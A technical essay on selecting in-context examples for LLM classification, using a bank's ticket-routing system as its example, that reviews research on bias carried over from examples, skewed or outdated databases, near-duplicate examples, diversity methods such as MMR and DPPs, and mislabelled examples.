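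With the number of examples fixed, the number of positive answers the models gave rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples. Xu and colleagues then varied the share of positive labels within each group, for example by making malignant lesions more common among the examples with dark skin than among those with light skin. The gap between the models' average predictions for the two groups reached about 30 percentage points for skin tone and about 10 for men and women on the X-rays. Xu and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger for skin tone because the models could recognise it from a photograph much more reliably than they could recognise sex from an X-ray.

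A database can therefore have the right share of positive cases overall and the wrong share within each group. Even when the examples had equal shares of positive cases in both groups, a model's predictions could still differ between them. Without examples, GPT-4o predicted malignancy about equally often for both skin groups, but with balanced examples it did so about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin. Gemini had a gap of about 20 points without examples, and balanced examples narrowed it a little. The skin test had only 104 images, so 10 points is about five images in one group, and all three models date from 2024.

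The same carry-over happens when a model writes new cases instead of labelling them. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, had four open models generate rows of personal data, such as census records, from 20 to 80 examples. They describe the output as a mixture:

$$D_G \approx (1-\alpha_k)\,D_0 + \alpha_k\,\Phi(D_P)$$

$D_0$ is what the model generates without examples, $D_P$ is the mix of cases in the prompt, and $\Phi$ is how the model reproduces that mix. The weight $\alpha_k$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly $k$ examples influence the output. Consistent with this, the measurements showed that one racial group's share of the output rose linearly with its share of the examples, and more steeply when there were more examples.

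Recasens and colleagues also raised the share of high earners among the women in the examples while keeping it at one half among the men. The share of high earners rose among the generated women and stayed near one half among the generated men, even though the prompt told the model to write equal numbers of each. In another test, the examples made high incomes more common for Black women and white men and less common for white women and Black men. The output reproduced this pattern, which a check of sex alone or race alone can miss. A check for skew therefore has to count combinations of attributes as well as single ones.

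Neither of these studies used similarity search. *The Silent Amplifier* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compared four ways of choosing examples, including random choice and similarity. The task was to name the emotion in sentences that differed in the gender or race suggested by a name or pronoun. The study repeated each test with different random samples of 400 sentences as the database.

Compared with no examples, random examples often left the average gap between groups unchanged or smaller, but the largest gap across repetitions tended to grow. In the case that Guo and colleagues examined most closely, OPT-6.7B with examples recognised 88% of the sad sentences about women and 42% of those about men. Without examples, the figures were 52% and 68%. OPT-6.7B had the largest swings of the models tested, so this case shows how bad one draw can be rather than what usually happens. But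 a bank has only one database, and if that is a bad draw, a good average over other draws doesn't help. Similarity search wasn't generally worse than random choice in this study, and for OPT-6.7B it reduced the largest gap of this kind from 47 points to 22. The models were mostly old and small.

Similarity search looks worse in Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, at least for one attribute. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, to detect glaucoma with eight examples per prompt. The gaps in the table are differences in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups, in percentage points:

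| Choice of examples | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap | Race gap | Ethnicity gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 5.1 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Random | 65.0 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Most similar | 65.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Balanced (FADS) | 66.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

The last row shows the paper's own method, Fairness-Aware Demonstration Selection. It sorts the stored cases into clusters and keeps those in which both groups and both labels are about equally common. For each new case, it then takes the same number of close matches from each combination of group and label. With eight examples and two groups, that means two positive and two negative cases from each group.

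Li and colleagues blame the gaps on demographic imbalance among the examples, since imbalance and gap size correlate at 0.67 across attributes and selection methods. Their ethnicity results fit this explanation poorly, because random examples were slightly more unbalanced than similar ones but produced a smaller gap (8.5 points against 15.0). The results for FADS are also doubtful, because another table in the paper reports exactly the same accuracy, gender gap and race gap for FADS with eight examples as this table reports for similarity search. At least one of the tables must be wrong. Even if the FADS figures here are correct, FADS reduces the average gap by only 0.3 points compared with random choice, which is weak evidence for balanced selection.

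### Whether minority examples improve fairness at no cost

An earlier result was more encouraging. Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, reported that examples from the smaller group made predictions fairer without making them less accurate. In one test, GPT-3.5 predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The fairness ratio below is the rate at which it predicted a high income for women divided by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates:

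| Examples | Accuracy (%) | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 0.41 |
| Half women, half men | 73.1 | 0.65 |
| Women only | 73.3 | 0.68 |
| Women only, all with low incomes | 72.3 | 0.67 |

Most of the improvement came from having examples at all. Replacing the examples of men with examples of women raised the ratio by only another 0.03, but did not reduce accuracy.

In a further test, Hu and colleagues changed only the recorded sex of the people in the examples. When they relabelled women as men, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.2% and the fairness ratio fell from 0.71 to 0.59. When they relabelled men as women, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 70.9% and the ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.59. Their own experiment shows a small trade-off between fairness and accuracy, although it used a single random sample of examples.

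Later work supports only part of the claim. It confirms that the mix of examples affects the gaps between groups, but not that adding examples from the smaller group closes those gaps without making other results worse. On skin images, Xu and colleagues found that examples made GPT-4o better on dark skin and worse on light skin, whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or both equally. FADS produced a smaller ethnicity gap than similarity search but a larger race gap.

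These studies use different measures from the income test and do not repeat it. A model can predict high incomes at equal rates for men and women by making more mistakes, which the fairness ratio would not reveal. A developer who wants to add a quota for one group should therefore measure accuracy for every group, with and without the quota.

### Natural shares and old cases

In Bodner's study of decision models, retrieved examples raised the main model's accuracy by 5.9 to 11.2 points on three datasets when every class had the same number of stored cases. The gains were much smaller with more realistic databases:

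| Database | New cases | Gain over no examples (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers per class | Bank queries | 11.2 |
| Equal numbers per class | Financial tweets | 8.7 |
| Equal numbers per class | General requests to an assistant | 5.9 |
| Natural shares | Legal clauses | 1.9 |
| Consumer complaints from 2023 | Complaints from 2024 | 2.6 |
| Consumer complaints from 2025 | Complaints from 2026 | 0.05 |

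The rows differ in the kind of text as well as in shares and age, so they don't show that natural shares and age remove most of the benefit. On the legal clauses, a database with equal shares did only 1.4 points better than the one with natural shares. In preliminary tests with equal shares, Bodner had found gains of only 1.0 to 1.4 points on complaints and legal clauses, which are long texts. The gain from year-old complaints was larger, at 2.6 points. Natural shares therefore seem to reduce the gain by a point or two, and these comparisons don't isolate the effect of age. The bank may gain more because its tickets are short, but it should not expect 11 points from a skewed database just because a balanced one gave that gain on bank queries.

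The test on complaints from 2026 involved an extreme and sudden change. Credit reporting made up 74% of the 800 stored complaints but 3% of the new ones. In the source data, its share was between 63% and 83% in every month of 2025, then dropped to about 3% on 1 January 2026.

Under these conditions, retrieved examples barely changed accuracy, which was 76.9% with them and 76.8% without. A conventional classifier trained on the same 800 complaints scored 42.4%. This supports the 2023 finding that skewed data does less harm in a prompt than in training. Presumably the retriever left out most of the credit-reporting cases when a new complaint was about a mortgage, whereas the classifier had been trained on all of them.

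An unchanged average can hide losses in small classes. In a preliminary test on complaints, retrieval raised the share of cases that the model got right from 60.4% to 81.3% for debt collection, the largest class, but lowered it from 80% to 60% for payday loans, one of the smallest. The lowest recall in any class is therefore a useful measure when testing such a system.

A developer might try to correct for skew by stating in the prompt how common each class is. This works only if the figures are current. Bodner tried it on 1,900 of the complaints from 2026:

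| Class shares stated in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 77.1 |
| True shares for 2026 | 79.2 |
| Shares for 2025 | 67.7 |
| Shares estimated from 100 labelled recent complaints | 80.0 |

Giving the model last year's class shares lowered its accuracy by 11.5 points compared with giving it the true shares, and by 9.4 points compared with giving it none. The outdated shares led the model to assign 23% of the complaints to credit reporting, a class that had shrunk to 3%. The size of the loss is uncertain, since there were only eight classes and the 90% interval ran from 1.3 to 20.4 points. The result also did not pass the study's stricter test. Six other models lost 3.9 to 16.3 points of accuracy, but none of those losses was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

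Even stating the true share of each label in the prompt can help or hurt. It raised accuracy by 1.9 points in one run and lowered it by 0.4 points in another. In a test on toxic messages, it reduced the proportion of toxic messages that the model caught from 39.4% to 33.0%. This drop is to be expected, because telling the model that toxic messages are rare is likely to make it choose that label less often.

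None of these tests covers a rule change like the one that moved unrecognised payments to Disputes and left ticket 57 outdated. Bodner's tests changed only the mix of cases. The new rule changed the right answer, so ticket 57 and all the older tickets on the same subject now have the wrong label. The results on clusters of wrong labels are therefore the better guide to the damage.

The bank can limit that damage by storing a date with every ticket and relabelling or removing the affected tickets whenever a rule changes. Someone has to search for those tickets, but only once per rule change. Deleting every ticket above a certain age takes less work but reduces coverage more. If half of the tickets are over a year old, a one-year limit would leave Loans with about six tickets.

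### Cases with no close neighbour

Retrieval can lower accuracy when the database holds too few cases of a kind. When Bodner's databases held only one case per class, retrieved examples lowered accuracy on complaints from 75.0% to 72.4% and on helpdesk requests from 30.1% to 24.5%. With five cases per class, retrieved examples beat no examples by 3.1 points on two other datasets. Poorly matched examples can also be worse than none. In the preliminary tests, 20 random examples changed accuracy by between −5.9 and +3.0 points, whereas the 20 closest ones raised it by 3.0 to 6.3.

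The problem can be worse for a model trained to rely on close matches. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task, which changes the model's weights. They varied how they chose the training examples, then tested each model on new cases with examples that ranged from unrelated to nearly identical. The tasks were translation, turning requests into structured commands, and writing database queries.

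Models trained with random examples learned the task but gained little from close matches, while those trained with the most similar examples used close matches well. In most of the tests, however, the latter did worse than the other fine-tuned models when no stored case was close. They had learned less of the task itself and were somewhat more prone to copy from the prompt, even from examples barely related to the new case. Database queries were an exception because there were so few stored cases that the "most similar" examples were often barely related, and the models in effect trained on a mixture of close and distant matches.

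Malu and colleagues therefore recommend mixing the training prompts. Some contain only random examples, some contain only similar ones, and some contain one similar example among random ones. They also add a paraphrase of the training case to a fraction of the prompts, so that training includes some very close matches. Models trained this way did well, or close to the best, at every level of similarity. The method adds a preparation step before training, which includes producing the paraphrases.

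This matters if the bank fine-tunes a model on its own tickets. A model trained with only close matches might handle the first written message about a death worse than one trained with no examples. For a model that hasn't been fine-tuned this way, the study only indirectly supports leaving poor matches out of the prompt.

### Finding the gaps and compensating for them

The bank can start by comparing each class's share of the database with its share of live traffic. A clerk can label 100 recent tickets in less than two hours, at one minute each. Bodner's result suggests that such a sample is good enough for estimating the large classes. It is too small for the rare ones, since a class with 1.2% of the traffic will be absent from 30% of such samples. About 250 tickets give a 95% chance of seeing that class at least once. Records of which team finally resolved each ticket cover far more cases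 and need no extra labelling, although they include any routing mistakes that nobody corrected. To look for skew between groups of customers, the bank also needs data on those groups, which it may have good reasons not to collect.

The next step is to list the kinds of case that have no close neighbour. The program only has to record the highest similarity score for each new ticket. A clerk can then read the 50 lowest-scoring tickets each month and note what they have in common.

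This would probably miss the bereavement cases, since a message like "Please close my late father's savings account" closely resembles an ordinary request to close an account. Comparing the list of teams with the labels in the database takes a minute and shows that Bereavement has no tickets. Tickets that staff had to reroute by hand are another good place to look for gaps.

The model can help flag gaps if its list of answers includes "none of these". Bodner measured how well the probability of this option separated requests that fit a class from those that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With retrieved examples, the score was 0.999 for requests far from every class but 0.918 for near misses, which came from ten BANKING77 classes left out of the list. Without examples, the score for near misses was 0.805. Near misses are the harder problem for the bank too, and however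 it handles "none of these", some ordinary tickets will end up in a queue for a person to read.

The best way to fill a gap is with real cases. The bank could turn notes of past calls to the bereavement team into tickets, though this would take some staff time and the examples wouldn't sound quite like written messages. Adding a one-line description of the team to the prompt takes less work. In Bodner's tests, descriptions added 25 points when the options had invented names and almost nothing when the names were already clear. "Bereavement" is a clear name, so the description should include details that aren't obvious from it, such as whether this team or Accounts closes the account.

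If a class has some cases in the database but retrieval mostly returns those of a larger class, the bank can rebalance retrieval. Nejjar and colleagues build a second database that represents cases in inverse proportion to their original numbers, so that rare cases become common. For each new case, they take neighbours from both databases. The bank could use a milder version, with 12 tickets per team in the second database, and retrieve two examples from each database, skipping any ticket it has already picked. For the question about paying off a loan with a credit card, the prompt might then show two Loans tickets and two Cards tickets instead of one Loans ticket and three Cards tickets.

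Rebalancing will give ordinary card questions less closely matched examples, because half of them now come from a database with only 12 Cards tickets. If live traffic has the same mix of categories as the original database, and rebalancing spoils just 1% of the answers on Cards tickets, the bank loses about six correct answers in every 1,000 tickets. Only 12 of those 1,000 tickets belong to Loans, so rebalancing would have to correct the answers on half of them to make up for the loss. It makes sense only if a misrouted loan ticket costs the bank a lot more than a misrouted card ticket.

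A limit on the number of examples per team is easier to build but has a similar drawback. If no team may fill more than two of the four places, the prompt for a plain question about a late card will include two examples from other teams. The next section covers selecting for structural variety, which changes the mix differently.

The bank could also leave the examples alone and correct the model's bias towards certain labels afterwards. A standard method gives the model the same prompt with a meaningless text in place of the new case, records which labels it favours and adjusts for them. The bank would need to do this only once if the examples were fixed, but with retrieved examples each prompt has its own bias. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that a separate estimate for each query can be prohibitively expensive. If each estimate takes three extra calls,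 the bank makes four calls per ticket instead of one.

Finally, the program can leave out the examples when the closest ticket scores below a threshold. To find the threshold, the bank routes its held-back tickets with and without examples, groups them by their highest similarity score and looks for the score below which examples stop helping. The estimate will be rough because few tickets fall into the lowest group. If that group holds 20 of 400 tickets, each ticket changes its accuracy by five percentage points.

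The bank then has to maintain two prompts, and the one without examples must explain the teams and the answer format in words. A new encoder will produce different scores, so the bank will need a new threshold. The threshold also does not help with messages like the one about the late father's account, whose closest match has a high score but is labelled with the wrong team.

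## Choosing examples that do not repeat each other

Near-duplicates can crowd other examples out of the prompt, even when every label is correct and no kind of case is missing. Tickets 338 to 340, for example, are three login complaints from the same customer.

### Why the closest cases resemble each other

The retriever scores each ticket separately, so two identical tickets get identical scores. If one makes the top four, the other usually does too.

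Close matches tend to resemble each other even when they are not copies. If two stored tickets have cosine similarities $s_1$ and $s_2$ to the new ticket, their similarity to each other is at least

$$s_1 s_2 - \sqrt{(1 - s_1^2)(1 - s_2^2)}$$

If two retrieved tickets each have a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the query, their similarity to each other is at least 0.62. If each scores 0.95, it is at least about 0.8. Prompts therefore become more repetitive as the database grows and its matches get closer to the query.

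Redundant examples are most clearly a problem when a new case has several parts. Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, give the request "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow", which a model must turn into a calendar command. Similarity search returns two examples that both ask for a meeting with Jim tomorrow. Neither shows the command for looking up someone's manager, and the model gets that part wrong. An example requesting a meeting with "Doug and his boss" next week is less similar but includes the missing command, and the model succeeds when that example is in the prompt.

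### How repetition adds weight

Near-duplicates also give extra weight to whatever they share. If one clerk sent tickets 338 to 340 to the wrong team, the prompt would present one mistake as three separate pieces of evidence.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the effect of exact copies. They gave Llama and Falcon models ten labelled film reviews and asked for the label of another review. Some prompts already contained that review with its label, once or four times. The labels were normal, swapped between positive and negative, or arbitrary.

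One copy raised accuracy with the swapped and arbitrary labels, but accuracy stayed below 100% under all three labellings. With four copies, it reached 100% under all three, and the models hardly differed. Kossen and colleagues consider this behaviour sensible, since a single example might be mislabelled. The result also fits the copying effect, which was strong but did not always occur with one identical example.

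The copies followed the same labelling as the other examples, so the experiment doesn't show that four copies can outweigh six conflicting examples. Real near-duplicates are usually paraphrases, which presumably have a weaker effect. But repetition can have a strong effect even when it carries no information about the case. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1.

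The order of the examples may add to the problem. Many systems put the closest match last, next to the new case. Near-duplicates of that match have almost the same similarity score, so they also appear near the end of the prompt. Kossen and colleagues found that models rely more on examples in that position.

### Maximal marginal relevance

One remedy is to choose the examples one at a time and penalise each candidate for resembling those already chosen. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) does this with the score

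$$\text{MMR}(x) = \lambda\,\text{sim}(q, x) - (1 - \lambda)\max_{x' \in S}\,\text{sim}(x, x')$$

Here $q$ is the new case, $x$ a candidate and $S$ the set of examples chosen so far. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the score depends on similarity to the new case. The program first takes the candidate closest to the new case, then repeatedly adds the candidate with the highest score until the prompt is full.

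Suppose the program has chosen ticket A, which has a similarity of 0.92 to the new ticket, and that $\lambda$ is 0.7. Two candidates remain:

| Candidate | Similarity to the new ticket | Similarity to A | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.343 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.44 |

Plain retrieval would take B, but MMR takes C. (The example assumes that the program compares stored tickets with each other by a different measure, such as shared words. If one encoder measured everything, A and C would have a similarity of at least 0.50. C would then score at most 0.41, which still beats B.)

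With these numbers, the method selects B when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.84, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is plain retrieval. A developer has to set $\lambda$ by testing, and a value that suits one task may not suit another.

The penalty uses the candidate's highest similarity to any chosen example. Some variants use the average instead, which can let a near-copy through. If a candidate has a similarity of 0.98 to one chosen example and 0.30 to two others, the highest is 0.98 but the average is 0.53.

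### Determinantal point processes

MMR compares a candidate with one chosen example at a time. A determinantal point process (DPP) scores the whole set by giving each possible set of examples a probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two examples with similarity $s$, this is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

The determinant is 0.04 for A and B and 0.84 for A and C, so the second pair is about 21 times as likely to be chosen. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape spanned by the examples' vectors, so it is 0 when two vectors point the same way. Two exact copies can therefore never be chosen together.

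With three or more examples, a DPP can detect repetition that MMR would partly miss. If two examples have nothing in common and the vector of a third lies halfway between theirs, the third has a similarity of only 0.71 to each. The determinant of the set is still 0, because the third vector is a combination of the other two.

The determinant of this matrix ignores the new case, so a set of irrelevant but varied examples would score well. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, therefore add a relevance score $r_i$ for each example:

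$$\log\det(L'_S) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i \in S} r_i + \log\det(L_S)$$

$L_S$ is the similarity matrix of the set $S$, and $L'_S$ is the same matrix adjusted for relevance. A smaller $\lambda$ gives relevance more weight. If the similarities to the new ticket serve as relevance scores, B gains 0.11/$\lambda$ over C from relevance, while C gains about 3.05 over B from the determinant. The method therefore selects C at $\lambda = 0.1$ and B at $\lambda = 0.01$.

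Finding the best set of examples exactly is infeasible for a large database. Ye and colleagues first retrieve a shortlist of, say, 100 examples, then build the set by repeatedly adding the one that raises its score most, which takes negligible extra time. They also train the encoder, using a language model to rate sets of examples by how probable they make the right answer.

Gupta and colleagues compared this trained DPP with the trained retriever it builds on, which ranks examples separately. On tasks that turn requests into formal commands, the DPP raised the average score of Codex, an OpenAI model for code, from 58.5% to 64.0%. The score of the much smaller GPT-Neo went from 38.3% to 38.1%.

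### Covering the parts of an answer

Both methods reward difference for its own sake. Coverage-based selection instead lists what the new case needs and looks for examples that supply it. Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, developed a version for translating requests into programs. It works in four steps:

1. A small fine-tuned model drafts the program for the new request.
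2. The software breaks the draft into its connected pieces and sorts them from largest to smallest.
3. For each piece not yet covered, it retrieves the most similar stored case whose program contains that piece.
4. It removes from consideration every case with the same program template as the one just chosen.

The draft can be wrong as a whole and still contain most of the right pieces. A simpler version skips the draft and covers the words of the request. Levy and colleagues tested both, along with a DPP, on Codex with 24 examples per prompt. The table gives the percentage of programs that were exactly right:

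| Test | Most similar | DPP | Words covered | Program pieces covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar or staff requests, separately | 81.7 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 86.0 |
| Both in one request, 32 such cases stored | 50.3 | 59.7 | 69.7 | 73.5 |
| Both in one request, none stored | 17.0 | 34.7 | 35.3 | 0.3 |
| Geography questions with longer programs | 64.3 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |

Coverage helped most when the new request combined parts that rarely occurred together in the database. The 0.3% result shows the main weakness of relying on drafts. The small model had never seen a combined request, so its drafts were useless and the program searched for the wrong pieces. Covering words instead of pieces avoided this problem.

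Four examples chosen to cover program pieces did about as well as 24 chosen by similarity. On one set of geography questions, choosing examples this way raised the average number of different pieces in the prompt from 306 to 505, while the examples' average similarity to the new question fell only from 0.46 to 0.42.

Gupta and colleagues made coverage more general by dropping the draft and the training. For each token of the new case, their method takes the best match that any chosen example offers, then adds up these values:

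$$\text{cover}(q, S) = \sum_{t \in q}\, \max_{x \in S}\, c(t, x)$$

Here $c(t, x)$ measures how well example $x$ matches token $t$ in its context. A near-copy of a chosen example hardly improves any token's best match, so the method needs no separate penalty for repetition.

With Codex and eight examples, choosing the examples as a set by a token-level measure raised the average score on command and query tasks to 70.3%, from 53.4% with cosine similarity. Ranking examples separately by the same measure reached 61.2%, so the variety gained by choosing them as a set added only about nine of the 17 points.

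On other tasks, choosing examples as a set often made no difference or did harm:

| Task | Model | Ranked separately (%) | Chosen as a set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Codex | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| Questions about numbers in a text | Codex | 68.1 | 66.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | GPT-Neo | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | GPT-Neo | 90.9 | 61.5 |

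Gupta and colleagues note that their method can sacrifice the relevance of individual examples to cover parts of the input that other examples miss. This is risky with a film review, for instance, because once the chosen examples cover the words that express the verdict, the method selects others that match the plot and the actors, which have no bearing on the label.

### When variety beats similarity

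The most direct comparison across tasks comes from Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*. They tested random examples, the closest examples and two methods that add variety. One first reduces the database to 100 mutually dissimilar cases and then takes the closest of these. The other, "balanced" in the table, works like MMR with equal weights but penalises the average similarity. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with four examples, in per cent:

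| Task | Random | Closest | Closest of 100 varied cases | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.3 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| Commonsense questions | 71.2 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| School mathematics | 82.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.0 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| Geography database queries | 12.5 | 62.8 | 33.8 | 71.1 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that variety helps on harder tasks, and their results on database queries support this well. The balanced method scored 8 to 11 points higher than choosing the closest examples with Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, and the gain shrank only a little as models got larger. The gain was also larger on hard questions, which a fine-tuned model got wrong without examples, than on easy ones (10.7 points against 5.1). Random examples did very badly, so examples for these queries need to be both varied and relevant.

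The other hard tasks support the conclusion less well. On school mathematics, all four methods were within half a point of each other. On reading comprehension, random examples did best, and the balanced method was no better than plain similarity. Repetition can't fully explain this, because random examples also did better when the prompt contained only one (68.6% against 67.0%). Similar passages may be worse examples for this task. Xiao and colleagues suspected that irrelevant text in the passages was misleading the model. When they cut it from the examples and the test passages, the closest examples improved by 2.6 points and the closest of the varied cases by 2.1, but similarity was still slightly behind.

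Variety may also be safer when the stored cases differ from the new ones. When film reviews served as examples for other film reviews, choosing the closest ones beat the balanced method by 1.5 points on Llama. When the stored cases were shopping reviews instead, the two methods were practically equal, at 89.5% for the closest examples and 89.6% for the balanced method.

### Scoring an example by its influence

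These methods judge repetition by comparing the examples with each other. Yilmaz, Petrova and colleagues (2026), in *TraceICL*, start from the model's answer instead. They define the influence of example $d$ as the change in the model's predictions when that example leaves the prompt:

$$I(d) = \mathbb{E}_q\, \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid D, q)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid D \setminus \{d\}, q)\big)$$

$D$ is the set of examples in the prompt, and $p$ is the model's probabilities for each answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over new cases. When two examples are near-duplicates, each has almost no influence while the other stays in the prompt, so a program that used this score would have to remove them one at a time.

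To save time, TraceICL estimates this by adding each candidate to a prompt with no other examples and measuring how much the answer changes. This shortcut can't detect repetition, because two copies of an influential example will each have a large effect when tested separately. The system therefore also uses MMR, replacing similarity to the new case with influence.

On five tasks that combine images and text, this selector alone raised a vision-language model's average score only slightly, from 58.8 to 59.5 with four examples. The paper also describes its system as using the same examples as the baseline, so it is unclear what the selector changed.

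An influential example isn't necessarily useful. Ticket 212, the card question labelled Loans, could move the model's answer a long way in the wrong direction. The removal measure of Qiu and colleagues avoids this problem because it is based on the change in error, but it requires cases with known answers. The TraceICL shortcut doesn't need known answers but takes one model call per candidate, so even a shortlist of 20 tickets would add 20 calls for each new ticket.

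### Repeating hard examples on purpose

Some repetition may be useful. *Refract ICL* (Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) repeats examples that are hard for the model. The model first answers every stored case without examples. If a retrieved case is one it got wrong, the method adds a second copy at the end of the list of examples. Each example also shows the model's original answer next to the correct one, to highlight past mistakes.

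The prompt includes a second copy because these models process text from left to right, so they can't take later examples into account when they reach an early one. Repeating the example at the end lets the model relate it to all the others.

On Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can take in about two million tokens, the full method usually gave small gains over retrieval alone, mostly on tasks with few possible answers. Akula and colleagues also tested the method without repetition on 11 tasks. Repetition never reduced a score, but it added at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 and made no difference on six tasks. An older Gemini model with a much shorter input limit often did worse with the full method when there were few examples, by up to 0.30.

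These results don't contradict the case against near-duplicates. Akula and colleagues repeated what the model had got wrong, whereas tickets 338 to 340 repeat a problem because one customer wrote three times. Their prompts also had plenty of room, while a second copy in the bank's prompt would take up a quarter of the space.

The method depends on correct labels, because a mislabelled case looks like a hard one. Suppose 10% of the bank's labels are wrong and the model, without examples, is right on 70% of tickets. Out of 100 tickets, the model will disagree with about 27 correct labels and up to 10 wrong ones. Wrong labels could make up 10 of the 37 repeated tickets, or 27%, compared with 10% of the database.

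Selection also matters in very long prompts. When Akula and colleagues put 2,000 examples in the prompt, retrieved examples with balanced classes beat random ones on two of the tasks. Near-duplicates no longer push out other cases at that length, but they still add weight to whatever they repeat.

### Matching the method to the task

Variety helps most when no single stored case contains all the parts of an answer. For the customer who asks to close a savings account and move the money, one example about closing accounts and another about transfers would be more useful than two about closing accounts. For the same reason, if the bank wanted its model to write database queries or a sequence of account actions, it should try coverage or MMR before plain similarity.

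Ordinary ticket routing is more like the film review task, where the most similar examples worked best. Pushing hard for variety could replace a good Cards example with a ticket from another team. A milder approach is to rank tickets by similarity as before, but skip any whose similarity to a ticket already chosen is above, say, 0.95. For a new login complaint, the prompt would contain one of tickets 338 to 340 and three other tickets, perhaps about a locked account or a forgotten password. None of these studies tested such a filter on its own, so the bank would have to try several thresholds on its held-back tickets.

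The filter should leave the skipped tickets in the database. Similar tickets from different customers, handled by different clerks, are independent evidence that a label is right, and a clerk who checks labels will need them. If two near-identical tickets have different labels, the program should flag the pair for a clerk, because skipping one would hide the disagreement and might leave the wrong label in the prompt.

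Results conflict for mathematics and reading comprehension. When Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, random examples worked about as well as the closest ones or better. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Codex scored 60.6% on school mathematics and 62.7% on questions about numbers in a text with random examples, and 68.1% on both with examples ranked separately by the token-level measure. Choosing the examples as a set did not raise the scores further. A developer should therefore compare a better similarity measure with random examples before adding a method for variety.

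Repeating an example deliberately makes sense only when the prompt has spare room and someone has checked the labels of the hard cases. The bank could test this on a few local rules that the model keeps getting wrong, such as the rule that forgotten PINs go to the fraud team, though a sentence in the instructions would take less space than a second copy of an example.

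## Handling examples that contradict each other

Four tickets that don't repeat each other can still conflict. When a customer asks about a late transfer, the retriever may return ticket 415, which went to Transfers, and ticket 671, which went to Accounts. In experiments, models often don't choose the team that appears more often in the prompt.

### One wrong example among several

Jiao and colleagues used two tasks that a model can solve only from the examples. In the first, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which. One prompt contains 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, followed by the question 6 ? 3. Three examples fit addition and one fits subtraction, so the answer should be 9. In the second task, made-up words stand for colours and objects. If three examples translate "zandolex" as purple and one translates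 it as blue, the model should answer purple.

They tested four open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When every example was right, the models did well on both tasks:

| Model | Arithmetic, no examples (%) | Arithmetic, four examples (%) | Made-up words, no examples (%) | Made-up words, four examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35 | 84 | 3 | 95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 99 | 3 | 99 |
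| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 | 83 | 7 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 90 | 8 | 93 |

Jiao and colleagues then changed one example to follow a wrong rule, trying every position in the prompt. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average, and by as much as 58 points in arithmetic. It still fell when seven of eight examples were right. The size of the drop also depended on the wrong example's position, although every example carried the same amount of information.

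The new errors mostly followed the wrong example. In arithmetic, when the change turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B applied the wrong example's rule 81% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 71%. A random choice between the two wrong operations would have matched that rule about half the time.

The models made these errors even though the prompts told them to think step by step and the Qwen models ran in their extended reasoning mode. But the prompts didn't mention that an example might be wrong, and much larger models may do better.

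### What happens inside the model

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Jiao and colleagues used two tools to examine these layers. The first was a set of probes, simple classifiers that use a layer's numbers to detect whether a particular operation appears among the examples. With one wrong example in the prompt, the probes detected both the right and the wrong operation, most clearly in the early and middle layers. However, the probes' training data included prompts with only one example of an operation, so detecting the wrong operation shows that the model represents the wrong example, but not that it treats the wrong rule as a possible one for the new question.

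The second tool, the logit lens, translates each layer's numbers into the words that the model would produce if it stopped there. For this test, the prompt asked for the name of the operation. In the earlier layers, neither operation had a probability much above zero. In the layers near the end, the right operation reached 0.53 when all the examples were right. With one wrong example, the right operation reached 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22. The wrong operation had 36% of their combined probability, although only a quarter of the examples used it.

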